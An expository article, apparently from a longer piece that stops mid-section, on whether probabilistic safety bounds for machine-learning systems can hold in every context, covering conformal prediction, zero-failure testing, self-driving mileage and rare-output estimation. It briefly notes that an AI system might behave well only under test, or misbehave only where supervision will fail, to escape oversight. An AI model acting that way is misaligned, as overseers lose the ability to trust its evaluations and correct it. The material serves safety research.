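# Can a probabilistic safety guarantee for a machine-learning system hold in every deployment context?

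## What a probabilistic safety guarantee promises, and what "every context" could mean

A probabilistic safety guarantee is a proven upper bound on the chance that an AI system causes harm. It is stronger than a test score, which records how often the system went wrong in tested situations, because the bound must also hold in untested ones. Such proofs are difficult to obtain for machine-learning systems because the systems' behaviour comes from training data, and engineers cannot determine it by reading the code. Most existing proofs rely on some assumption about the situations the system will meet in use. Statistics and the theory of computation both bear on how much of that assumption can be dropped before the bound becomes false, or true but useless.

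Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, describe their long-term goal as "a probabilistic guarantee that would apply in every context". A context is the whole situation in which the system acts on one occasion, including its input and surroundings. In the simplest version of their mathematics, it is a pair consisting of the current state of the world and the action under consideration. They propose to compute a new bound on the probability of harm in each context, when the system is about to act, and to refuse the action if the bound is too high.

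A similar aim appears as a formula in Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of a programme at the British research agency ARIA:

> for every C in I: P(unsafe trajectory, starting from C) ≤ p%

Here C is an initial condition of the system's deployment environment, I is an infinite family of "plausible" initial conditions, and a trajectory is everything that happens afterward. Dalrymple writes that these guarantees get little research because people commonly think they are either impossible or not worth the trouble. ARIA has since revised the thesis, but still refers in it to fields that demand quantitative assurances of safety.

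Both proposals start from dissatisfaction with testing. An evaluation asks a model a finite set of questions and estimates how often its answers are unsafe. Any problem it finds is real, but Dalrymple argues that even when it finds none, a user may phrase a request in a way that no question covered, or build the model into a larger program that calls it repeatedly (a "scaffold"), and there are even more possible scaffolds than possible prompts. Red-teaming, in which skilled people try to provoke the worst output they can, adds human ingenuity but takes a lot of human time and gives very little assurance about anything the team did not try.

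In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, a plain-language account of the same work, Bengio calls such tests spot checks and adds that an AI system might recognise a test and behave well while it lasts. Asking more questions can shrink the gaps in a question set, but if the system behaves differently under test, more testing of the same sort only produces more evidence about how it behaves under test.

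### Why a probability and not certainty

For some narrow properties, engineers can prove that a system never fails. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop that Rajeev Alur organised, gives the example of ACAS Xu, a family of neural networks that keep unmanned aircraft from colliding with other aircraft. Verification tools can check how these networks respond across whole ranges of inputs. The participants thought such worst-case guarantees were generally difficult to obtain, partly because the tools scale badly and partly because even these proofs need assumptions about the environment. They also worried that a system built around exaggerated worst cases could be so cautious that it is less safe. And a system that acts among people faces outcomes that depend on chance, so even a perfect model of a hospital ward would yield probabilities.

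Certainty also runs into a theorem. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, study guards, which are programs that read a language model's output and either pass it or block it. They call a guard exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. The theorem has three conditions:

- The policy is a fixed set of forbidden strings.
- The guard is an algorithm that always finishes with a verdict.
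- The model can produce every finite string.

Under these conditions, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can determine, for any string, whether the policy forbids it.

The proof uses an exact guard to decide whether the policy forbids any given string. Since the model can produce every string, a search through prompts and random seeds will eventually find a prompt that produces the given one, and the guard can then judge the string with that prompt. But for some policies, no algorithm can decide which strings are forbidden. One example is a ban on programs that perform a certain harmful action when run. For any computation, one can write a program that silently carries out the computation and then performs the harmful action if the computation finishes. Deciding whether the ban covers this program requires deciding whether the computation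 finishes, which is Turing's halting problem and cannot be solved by any algorithm.

For an undecidable policy, every guard gives the wrong verdict on infinitely many outputs, and a guard that never lets a forbidden output through must block infinitely many permitted ones. If the guard is randomised, there is still some output on which it gives the wrong verdict with probability at least one half.

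These results have limited bearing on deployed systems. A model with a cap on output length can produce only finitely many strings, so an exact guard for it exists in principle, although for an undecidable policy no single algorithm can construct the guard for every cap. Amer and colleagues also point out that exact enforcement is possible for a ban on listed actions, if a monitor sees everything a program does as it runs and can block any step. Most importantly here, the theorem concerns the number of strings, regardless of how often they occur, so it sets no lower bound on average error. For any probability distribution over outputs, some finite set of strings carries more than 99.9% of the probability. A guard that passes the permitted strings in that set and blocks everything else lets nothing forbidden through, and it wrongly blocks a permitted output less than 0.1% of the time.

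The theorem rules out a perfect guard but allows a small error rate. Amer and colleagues therefore advise that a rule about meaning or effect should specify how often the guard may err, for which pattern of use, and against what kind of attacker. The attacker needs separate mention because attackers look for the outputs on which the guard fails. If one use in a thousand comes from an attacker, and half of those attacks succeed, one use in two thousand ends in a successful attack, however small the average error under ordinary use.

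### The parts of a guarantee

Suppose a system recommends drug doses to ten kinds of patient, all equally common. For nine of the kinds, a dose causes harm 0.1% of the time, and for the tenth, 9.1% of the time. The average harm rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 9.1% = 1%. Whether this system causes "at most 1% harm in every context" depends on whether the limit applies to the average over all patients or to each kind of patient separately.

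A probabilistic guarantee needs a safety specification, which defines harm precisely enough that each outcome either violates it or does not. Bengio and colleagues leave the content open and require only that harm be a yes-or-no event. Dalrymple gives a more detailed sample specification, which requires a probability below one in ten thousand that somebody comes to harm under the AI controller who would have been unharmed had it done nothing. Checking this requires a world model, a mathematical description of how the environment responds to the system's actions, to estimate what would have happened had the controller done nothing. The sample does not count patients whom the system could have helped but did not. Harm also depends on the surroundings. Participants in the workshop behind *Science of Safe AI* observed that a robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than one that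 spills it in the home of a person who needs assistance. A bound covers only the harms included in the specification.

The meaning of a guarantee also depends on what its probability ranges over. In the dosing example, the random elements are which patient arrives, how that patient reacts, and which earlier patients were in the test sample. The bound averages over everything inside the probability, but it must hold separately for each value of anything that follows the words "for every". Unknowns to which nobody can assign a probability naturally belong after "for every". The proof certificates Dalrymple has in mind take this form: for every value of certain unknown parameters, if condition A holds at one time, the probability of outcome B at a later time lies between two stated numbers.

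The tolerated rate of harm is ε, here 1%. A second number, δ, is the chance that the guarantee itself fails, typically because the test sample happened to make the system look safer than it is. A guarantee with both numbers states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the test sample, the system's harm rate is at most ε. Other guarantees use only ε and bound the average harm rate over all sources of randomness, including the test sample. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) compares the two forms. Suppose a certification procedure approves a system with a 10% harm rate one time in ten, and a harmless system otherwise. The average harm rate is 1%, so the procedure meets the averaged form with ε = 1%. It fails the two-number form with δ = 5%, because 10% of the time it approves a system with ten times the tolerated harm rate.

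The order of the quantifiers also matters, because a guarantee for each context separately is weaker than a guarantee for all contexts at once. Suppose testers certify each of the ten kinds of patient separately, with δ = 5% each time. The bound for any one kind holds with probability 95%, but the chance that all ten bounds hold together is about 60% if the tests are independent and can be as low as 50% if they are not. Bengio and colleagues prove the stronger guarantee in their more general setting. If the system's prior beliefs give some weight to the true theory of the world, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds at every time step and in every context at once.

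A test sample is evidence about later use only if some assumption connects the two. Statisticians usually assume that the data are either i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) or exchangeable. Data are i.i.d. when each case is an independent draw from one fixed distribution, and exchangeable when reordering the cases leaves their joint distribution the same. Every i.i.d. sequence is exchangeable, but an exchangeable sequence need not be i.i.d. The cards in a shuffled pack, for example, are exchangeable but not independent, because each card turned over changes the odds for the next. A record in which patients grow steadily sicker over the years is neither i.i.d. nor exchangeable.

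The weaker assumption, exchangeability, is enough for the basic result of conformal prediction, a method that uses held-out examples to set an error threshold with a proven average error rate. Angelopoulos and colleagues need i.i.d. data for the form with δ, because under exchangeability alone the sample frequencies may not settle near the true ones.

A result is distribution-free if it is valid whatever the underlying distribution is. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) defines the term with the words "for all distributions P", but the sample and the new case both come from the same P. Nobody needs to know the deployment distribution, from which the situations in use arise, but it must match the distribution used in testing. Any difference between the two is a distribution shift. In a covariate shift, the frequency of different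 inputs changes while the relation between input and outcome stays fixed, as when patients of the tenth kind become more common but react as before. The workshop participants called probabilistic methods in general brittle under distribution shifts and likely to miss rare events.

### Four readings of "every context"

Averaged over contexts, the dosing system meets its 1% bound exactly. Statisticians call this a marginal guarantee:

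> for every P: P(harm) ≤ ε

Barber and colleagues illustrate the weakness of a marginal guarantee with a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. Predictions that are right 95% of the time across all patients might be right 0% of the time for patients under 25, if predictions for older patients are accurate enough to keep the average at 95%. The marginal figure may well be the relevant one for a hospital manager who wants to know the total number of injuries, but it would be of little use to a patient under 25.

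That patient wants a conditional guarantee, one that holds within each context:

> for every P and almost every context x: P(harm | x) ≤ ε

"Almost every" allows exceptions only on a set of contexts with probability zero. On this reading the system fails, because the probability of harm is 9.1% and the limit is 1%. People also use "conditional" for guarantees that hold within each group of contexts, which is a much weaker requirement. The 9.1% is itself an average over a group, in which harm might be certain for one patient in eleven and never happen to the other ten.

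The marginal harm rate does limit the rate within any group. Barber and colleagues show that a group making up a share s of all cases cannot have a harm rate above the average divided by s. An average of 1% therefore allows a harm rate of up to 10% in a group containing a tenth of the patients, which the example nearly reaches, and up to 100% in a group containing a hundredth of them.

One can instead require the average to stay below ε under each distribution in some set. If patients of the tenth kind make up a share q of the total, the harm rate of the dosing system is 0.1% + 9% × q. This gives 1% at the original q = 10%, 1.9% at q = 20%, and 4.6% in a clinic where half the patients are of the tenth kind. Any increase in q therefore breaks the 1% bound, while a 2% bound would hold up to about q = 21%.

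The bound depends on which distributions belong to the set. If the set includes a clinic that sees only the tenth kind, the bound has to rise to 9.1%, and the requirement becomes the same as a guarantee for each kind separately. Angelopoulos and colleagues state more generally that a guarantee conditional on the input implies one under every covariate shift. The guarantee need not hold under other shifts. If a new medicine comes into use and patients start to react differently to the doses, all ten rates can change, and the old rates put no limit on the new ones.

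For a system that acts many times in a row, "every context" can also mean every step of a run. A bound on the risk at each step can allow a much larger risk over the whole run. Bengio and colleagues calculate that a 10% chance of harm at each step gives a 93% chance of harm somewhere in 25 steps. Suppose the dosing system gives 25 doses. If each dose goes to a new patient picked at random, the chance of at least one harm is 1 − 0.99²⁵, about 22%. If all 25 go to the same patient, and each dose carries its risk independently of the others, the chance is 2.5% for the nine safer kinds of patient and 91% for the tenth, an average of 11%. The harm rate per dose is 1% in both cases, but the total risk differs by a factor of two because it depends on how the contexts in a run are related. Without knowing that, one can say only that the total risk is at most the sum of the risks at each step, here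 25%.

Bengio and colleagues seek a bound for one action in one context, and it has to hold at each step. Dalrymple wants a bound on the whole trajectory, from each starting condition in a family that somebody has to declare plausible. For a given ε, the bound on the whole trajectory is much harder to meet. For a course of 25 doses to carry at most a 1% risk, each dose can carry a risk of only about 0.04%, and the dosing system exceeds that limit even for the nine kinds of patient it treats well.

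## Guarantees from test samples, and how rare a harm they can rule out

When the situations in deployment resemble those in the test, a finite sample can support a proof. One of the shortest such proofs comes from split conformal prediction. Suppose engineers have trained a model to predict how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. They set aside n patients who were not used in training, called the calibration set, and score each one by the gap between the predicted change and the actual change. They use these scores to pick a threshold τ, and give each later prediction a range that extends τ above and below it. The dosing system gives the drug only if every value in the range is safe. A patient can then be harmed only if the actual change falls outside the range, which means the patient's score is above τ. Limiting the chance of such a score therefore also limits the chance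 of harm.

The limit comes from counting ranks. If the n calibration patients and the new patient are exchangeable, the new patient's score is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (Duchi, 2025) sets out the standard argument from this fact. If τ is the calibration score whose rank, counting from the smallest, is (1 − ε)(n + 1) rounded up, then the new score exceeds τ with probability at most ε.

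With n = 999 and ε = 1%, the rank is 0.99 × 1,000 = 990, so τ is the 990th smallest score. The new score exceeds τ only if it ranks 991st or higher among all 1,000 scores. Those are ten of the 1,000 equally likely ranks, or 1%.

The proof does not depend on the model or the shape of the distribution, and Barber and colleagues note that any method of fitting the model will do. A poor model makes large errors, so its ranges are wide and the system declines to treat many patients, but the bound still holds. The guarantee is marginal, meaning that it is averaged over everyone who arrives, including patients the system declines to treat.

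If the engineers keep the same 999 patients but set ε = 0.01%, the rank is 0.9999 × 1,000 = 999.9, which rounds up to 1,000, but there are only 999 scores. Barber and colleagues then set the threshold to infinity. The range includes every possible reaction, so no dose qualifies as safe and the system treats nobody, which makes the guarantee true but vacuous. A new score will exceed the largest of 999 earlier ones with probability one in 1,000, so 0.1% is the smallest ε for which the threshold is finite. For 0.01%, the engineers would need at least 9,999 calibration patients.

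### The average guarantee and the sample in hand

The 1% in this example is an average over both new patients and possible calibration sets, but a hospital has only one calibration set. If scores are drawn independently from a continuous distribution, the true rate at which new scores exceed the 990th of the 999 calibration scores varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. The rate is above 1% in about 46% of sets.

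Duchi proves bounds that hold for the calibration set in hand, except with probability δ over the draw of that set. Under the simpler bound, the true rate is at most ε + γ, except with probability e^(−2nγ²). The threshold can be far too low only if many more calibration scores than expected were small, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, limits the chance of that. With n = 999, ε = 1% and δ = 5%, γ is 3.9%, so the hospital can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 4.9%. Duchi's sharper bound uses the fact that the count of a rare event varies little, and gives about 2.3%.

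An exact answer is also available. Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*, give the equation for the upper limit r when the threshold is the kth smallest of n scores:

> Σ (from j = 0 to n − k) C(n, j) rʲ (1 − r)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ

The left side is the probability that at most n − k of n independent scores land in a region that each one hits with probability r. For the 990th smallest of 999 scores and δ = 5%, r ≈ 1.6%. To be 95% confident of a rate below 1%, the hospital can set its threshold at the 995th smallest score. This requires no extra data, but the ranges become wider and the system treats fewer patients.

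The hospital gets the lowest bound by setting the threshold at the largest score. The sum then has a single term, (1 − r)⁹⁹⁹, and setting it equal to 0.05 gives r = 0.3%. The averaged guarantee for the same threshold is 0.1%, so requiring confidence in the particular sample makes the bound three times as large.

### What a clean record proves

The same equation applies to the plainest kind of test, in which testers run the system n times and record only whether harm occurred. Suppose it never did. A system with harm rate ε gets through n independent tests without harm with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. The upper limit is the rate at which this probability has fallen to δ:

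> (1 − ε)ⁿ = δ, so ε ≈ ln(1/δ) / n

For δ = 5%, the logarithm is almost exactly 3, so the 95% upper limit is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, at least one harm would have occurred during testing with a probability above 95%. Three hundred clean tests therefore rule out a harm rate above 1%, and ruling out a rate above one in a million takes three million. A single harm during testing raises the 3 to about 4.7, so the same conclusion would then require about 4.7 million tests.

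Better analysis of the same test record cannot remove this limit. A system that causes harm once in n uses on average has about a 37% chance of passing n tests without causing harm, and its record is then identical to that of a perfect system.

Testers can choose what counts as one test. The requirement in the previous section was at most a 1% risk of harm over a course of 25 doses. Testers who follow 300 complete courses and see no harm have shown this with 95% confidence, without assuming anything about how the risks of the 25 doses are related. The result still depends on later courses coming from the same distribution, the system staying the same, and somebody recognising harm whenever it occurs.

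### Very high reliability

Testing is practical when the tolerated rate is 1%, but not at the far lower rates that some industries require. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite the usual requirement for civil airliners of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour, and a requirement of 10⁻¹² per hour for a processor in urban trains. They do not consider the aircraft figure excessive, because in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a critical system that just meets it still has about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once, and each aircraft carries many such systems. By the 3/n rule, showing a rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for a single unit.

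Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long testers would have to wait to see one failure. If a system fails with probability 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission, the mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours. A single unit on test would take an average of 1.14 million years to fail, and with 10,000 units running side by side, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

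Their paper also examines two shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears, plot how the failure rate falls, and extend the curve to the required rate. They fitted such curves to six experimental programs. Even if the failure rate kept following the curve, finding the last bug that had to be fixed to reach the required rate would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

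The other shortcut is redundancy, such as having three teams write the same program separately and using the majority output. If each version gives a wrong output once in a million runs, and the versions fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in 10¹² runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

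Testing whether software versions fail independently would also take impractically long. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, two would fail together at a rate of around 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If the true rate were 10⁻⁷, a thousand times higher, a century of testing would still probably show no joint failure. The same reasoning applies to an AI system with a separate monitor. Multiplying their failure rates is valid only if they fail independently, and a test long enough to establish that could have measured the combined system's failure rate directly.

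Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar limit by a Bayesian route, in which the tester begins with beliefs about the failure rate and updates them. If all failure rates seem equally plausible beforehand, then after t₀ hours without failure the probability of surviving another t hours is

> t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t = t₀, the probability is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000. We would need to observe a billion hours without failure before it had an even chance of running for another billion.

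A tester with better grounds for confidence can start from a stronger belief, but the conclusion then rests almost entirely on that belief. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, a tester who wants assurance of a median time to failure of a million hours, but has time for only a thousand hours of testing, must essentially believe in the million hours before starting. A development method's good record gives only limited support for such a belief. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable system in each of n earlier projects, and nothing else is known, the probability that it will do so again is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 92% after ten successes. Makers of mechanical parts can load a part beyond anything it will meet in use and infer that it is safe under normal loads. Littlewood and Strigini see no general equivalent for software, which fails on particular combinations of events and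 has no single measure of stress that a tester could increase.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating systems at its most demanding safety level, while noting that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### The case of self-driving cars

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied these calculations to self-driving cars. It concluded that the cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. This would have taken the test fleets of the time tens or even hundreds of years. According to an article on the report, *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, the cars must drive 275 million miles without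 a fatal failure to show with 95% confidence that they cause at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the rate for American drivers. This figure follows from the 3/n rule, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million.

The larger figures are for showing that the cars are better than human drivers by a stated margin, which is harder. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) lists estimates of 5 billion miles from RAND for a 20% improvement, 5 billion from Volvo for 50%, and 30 billion from Mobileye for 99.9%. It criticises all three for using the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes, and proposes a method for records with zero to ten fatal crashes. This criticism doesn't apply to the figure of 275 million miles, because it comes from the binomial distribution.

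Waymo reports that it has since driven nearly that far, covering 271 million miles without a driver, with 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*). Whether these miles meet RAND's test depends on the number of fatal crashes, because the calculation assumes none. One fatal crash would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Miles driven by earlier versions of the software count only if later versions are at least as safe, and miles in the cities where Waymo operates are weak evidence of safety on other roads.

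The evidence is much stronger for common harms than for rare ones. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles, in which Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Over that distance, Waymo had about 64 crashes, and human drivers would have had about 200. That difference is far too large to be due to chance, but the comparison depends on how well the researchers matched the human driving to Waymo's.

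Waymo's record does not contradict RAND's conclusion, which was about proof before release. Waymo gathered most of its evidence while carrying passengers, so the public bore any risk in the meantime. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, a member of a City University group that reworked RAND's problem defends a more modest use of mileage. Developers always know something about a car before they put it on the road, so the useful question is how much a given number of clean miles adds to their existing confidence.

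### Extrapolating from the worst test results

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal 999 times and a dangerous answer once. Recording only a pass or a fail therefore reveals very little. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that it produces the harmful behaviour. Even if nothing goes wrong in a test, these probabilities can show which queries were most likely to produce the behaviour, and how quickly the highest probability rises as the test set grows.

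Their method assumes that this growth follows a particular curve. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest scores in the test. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives conditions under which the highest scores follow a Gumbel distribution. In the upper tail of that distribution, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. They fit that line and extend it to shares of queries too small to appear in the test.

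Suppose the worst query in a hundred has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the worst in a thousand has 10⁻⁴. If the trend is a straight line in these units, every tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here two thirds. The forecast is then 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or about 0.2%, for the worst query in 10,000, and about 1.7% for the worst in 100,000. Testing a thousand queries, none of which works more than about once in 10,000 attempts, would thus lead us to expect one that works about once in sixty attempts among 100,000 queries.

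For the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all designed to extract instructions for making the substance. The researchers used a small set of queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a large set, then checked the forecast against the large set. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, the result was within a factor of ten of the actual value in 86% of cases. Across all the combinations of sizes and models they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

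They also forecast the chance that at least one answer in the whole deployment would be harmful. As with the 25 doses, small risks accumulate, so this chance can be high even when no single query is dangerous. When made from 1,000 test queries, these forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

Forecasts like these help a developer decide whether to investigate further before a release, but they are not guarantees, because nothing bounds their error. The straight line may bend beyond the last data point, and ten points give little evidence of whether it will. Jones and colleagues propose adding uncertainty estimates in later work. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) discusses extreme value theory as a way to bound the risk of car crashes, and warns that its assumptions may not hold in most practical cases.

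Jones and colleagues also assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. They point out that attackers may adapt their queries to the model, and users may find new uses for a model as its abilities become known. The largest deployments they studied were about a thousand times the size of the test, while real deployments can involve billions of queries a day.

### Estimating rare outputs from inside the model

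Testers of a neural network have an advantage over testers of an aircraft component because they can compute exactly how the network processes any input. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) ask whether using these computations can replace some of the sampling. Their task, low-probability estimation, is to estimate the probability that a model's output has a given yes-or-no property, over a formally specified distribution of inputs, when the property is too rare to turn up in a random sample.

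Wu and Hilton ran their tests on three small language models, with one, two and four layers. The rare event was the model ranking one particular token (a word or piece of a word) as the most likely to come next. They used eight input distributions, such as random strings of English words or fragments of computer code, and target tokens whose probability of being ranked first was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method was limited to 65,536 runs of the model. To learn the true probabilities, they ran the model about 4.3 billion times for each distribution.

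Importance sampling methods search for inputs that trigger the rare output. They draw inputs from an altered distribution in which these triggers are more common, then correct for the alteration when counting. If a trigger is 1,000 times as frequent in the altered distribution, each appearance counts as a thousandth of an occurrence. The resulting estimate is correct on average, provided the search finds the triggers.

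The other family of methods needs no triggers. The most successful one records the model's internal activations for each sampled input, which are the numbers from which the model computes its final prediction. It splits each set of activations into the part that bears most directly on the target token and a remainder, then combines every first part with every remainder. This turns 65,536 real inputs into about 4.3 billion combinations, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the target token. The calculation is valid if the two parts are statistically independent.

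Importance sampling gave the better estimates in these experiments, and both families did better than ordinary sampling. But Wu and Hilton describe a model on which the search must fail. It outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled code that nobody can feasibly reverse. No search will find an input with a given hash, but anyone can estimate how often that hash occurs by treating the output as random. A search would face the same difficulty with a model that misbehaves only on a secret trigger phrase.

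In a more recent comparison of these families, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that for the rarest tokens, importance sampling often discovers no trigger and returns exactly zero, the most dangerous error in a safety test. The activation method tends to overestimate because its two parts are uncorrelated but not independent. Parulekar and Liu also object that Wu and Hilton adjusted the raw estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in a real application.

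Their own method estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. It might estimate a probability of 10⁻⁹ as nine successive steps that each have a probability of one in ten and are easy to sample. Because it samples the model's activations, it has to assume a distribution for them, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on that assumption. On the one-layer and four-layer models, it beat the older activation method when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the older method could do better because it tends to estimate too high.

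These experiments all concern single tokens from small models, and they produce estimates with no proven margin of error. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) still treats the problem as open. *Probabilistic Methods*, part of AISI's research agenda, explains that the problem is of interest because a system that intends to escape human supervision might misbehave only in the very rare cases where supervision will fail, which an ordinary test would almost never include.

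The method's most demanding assumption is a formally specified input distribution. Nobody can write down the distribution of requests that the public will send to a chatbot. Wu and Hilton suggest using a second generative model to produce the inputs, but the estimate then applies to that model's outputs, which may differ from what the public sends. They also suggest a distribution broad enough to give some probability, however small, to every input that could occur in deployment. Any particular trigger is then extremely rare, so the method has to be accurate at even smaller probabilities than those in the experiments.

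### Adding up the errors of a simulated test

Simulation has the same dependence on a model of the world. It lets a car drive millions of miles overnight, but the miles are drawn from the simulator's distribution. He and colleagues propose to account for the difference explicitly. Their subject is embodied AI, meaning systems such as cars and robots that act physically, and they define residual risk as the probability that a scenario drawn from real operation ends in failure. Engineers would first use formal verification to prove the system safe in as large a set of scenarios as they can. For the remaining scenarios, He and colleagues prove that the risk is below ε if

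> failure rate in simulation + sampling error + system-model error + environment-model error < ε

The sampling error is the gap between the failure rate in the simulated runs and the rate over infinitely many such runs. The system-model error is the change in risk when the real car, with its sensors and brakes, replaces the simulated one. The environment-model error is the further change when real traffic, weather and roads replace the simulated ones. The proof goes from the simulated failure rate to the real one in three steps and adds up the most that each step could raise it.

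The tolerated failure rate determines how demanding this is. He and colleagues quote targets of one failure in 10,000 items for robots that handle objects and 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for aircraft. About 30,000 trials with the real robot, all without a failure, would demonstrate the robot target without a simulator. The aircraft target seems to require simulation, and the three errors combined must stay below one in a billion.

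More computing time reduces only the sampling error. Suppose a car completes three million simulated journeys without a crash, which limits the simulated crash rate to one in a million. Suppose also that the car always crashes in a situation that occurs once in 10,000 real journeys but never in the simulator. The environment-model error is then one in 10,000, a hundred times the limit from the simulation, and a billion more simulated journeys would not reduce it.

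To bound this error, the engineers need real-world data, where the zero-failure bound applies again. If a situation has not occurred in n recorded journeys, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that it occurs in fewer than 3/n of journeys. They can collect more data than RAND's test drivers, because any vehicle can record traffic and ordinary cars cover far more ground than a test fleet. He and colleagues suggest using such data to estimate how much more common each scenario is in reality than in the simulator, but they acknowledge that this is hard for distributions as irregular and high-dimensional as those of traffic.

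Records of ordinary traffic help estimate only the conditions that do not depend on the automated car, such as the weather. Pedestrians may learn that the car always stops for them and step out more often, and somebody may try to make it crash. For conditions like these, He and colleagues would replace observed frequencies with the worst behaviour that could be expected given laws, regulations and knowledge of the domain.

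## Why a guarantee for each single context is impossible without assumptions

The guarantees in the previous section limit the average harm rate, but a patient would rather have a limit for their own case. Suppose the conditions for getting one are ideal, with no distribution shift, so the test patients and all later patients are independent draws from one distribution. As before, the model predicts a range of possible reactions, and the system gives the drug only if every value in the range is safe. The hospital wants the range to contain the patient's actual reaction with probability at least 1 − ε in each patient's context, whatever the distribution is.

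Vovk in 2012, and Lei and Wasserman in 2014, proved that no useful method can guarantee safety for each single context without assumptions if contexts never repeat exactly. As Barber and colleagues restate the result, any method with this guarantee produces ranges of infinite expected length at almost every context, except for contexts that have positive probability. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a sharper version, in which the method's range for any given context includes any given reaction, however absurd, with probability at least 1 − ε over the draw of the data.

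The theorem also rules out a method that gives short ranges when patients react in an orderly way and long ones only when they do not. It applies to every distribution in which contexts do not repeat, so a method that is valid for all such distributions must give uninformative ranges even when patients react in an orderly way.

### The region that no sample reached

A finite sample can miss some contexts entirely. Suppose the hospital has data on 1,000 patients, and consider a narrow region of contexts that contains one patient in 10,000. The probability that all 1,000 patients fall outside this region is (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. If they do, the data contain no information about the region, and every patient in it might react badly. More data do not solve the problem because the sample can still miss a smaller region. A sample of a million patients has the same 90% chance of missing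 a region that contains one patient in ten million.

Angelopoulos and colleagues turn this into a short proof. Choose a context x and a reaction y, and alter the distribution slightly: with a small probability η, the next patient has context x and reaction y, and otherwise the patient comes from the original distribution. In the altered world, context x has a positive probability and always leads to reaction y. The method's range at x must therefore include y with probability at least 1 − ε. But a sample of n patients from the altered world contains none of the added patients with probability at least 1 − nη, and it is then just like an ordinary sample. In the original world, the range at x must therefore include y with probability at least

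> 1 − ε − nη

With ε = 1% and η = 1/(10n), this is 89%. With η = 1/(1,000n), it is 98.9%. Since η can be as small as we like, the probability is at least 99%.

Barber and colleagues trace this kind of result to Bahadur and Savage, who showed in 1956 that no useful confidence interval for an average exists if the quantity can take any value. Suppose an auditor estimates the average cost of a treatment from 1,000 bills, and one bill in 10,000 is for a billion dollars. Those bills add $100,000 to the average, but about 90% of samples of this size contain none of them.

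Because harm is a yes-or-no event, a region containing one in every 10,000 patients can change the average harm rate by at most 0.01 percentage points. Marginal guarantees therefore remain possible, but the harm rate within the region could be anything from 0% to 100%.

The sharper theorem holds for any type of outcome, so it also covers a system that predicts only whether a dose will cause harm. If the system acts only when it has ruled out harm with this guarantee, it acts in any given context with probability at most ε. With ε = 1%, the hospital could do just as well by ignoring everything about the patients and giving the drug to one in a hundred, picked at random. No patient would then face more than a 1% chance of harm from the drug, but 99% would go without treatment.

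### Groups of a minimum size

The hospital might settle for a weaker guarantee, an error rate of at most 1% within every group that makes up at least a share s of all patients. One way to get this is to keep the average error rate at or below 1% × s, because the rate within a group is at most the average divided by the group's share. For s = 0.1%, this method requires an average error rate of at most one in 100,000.

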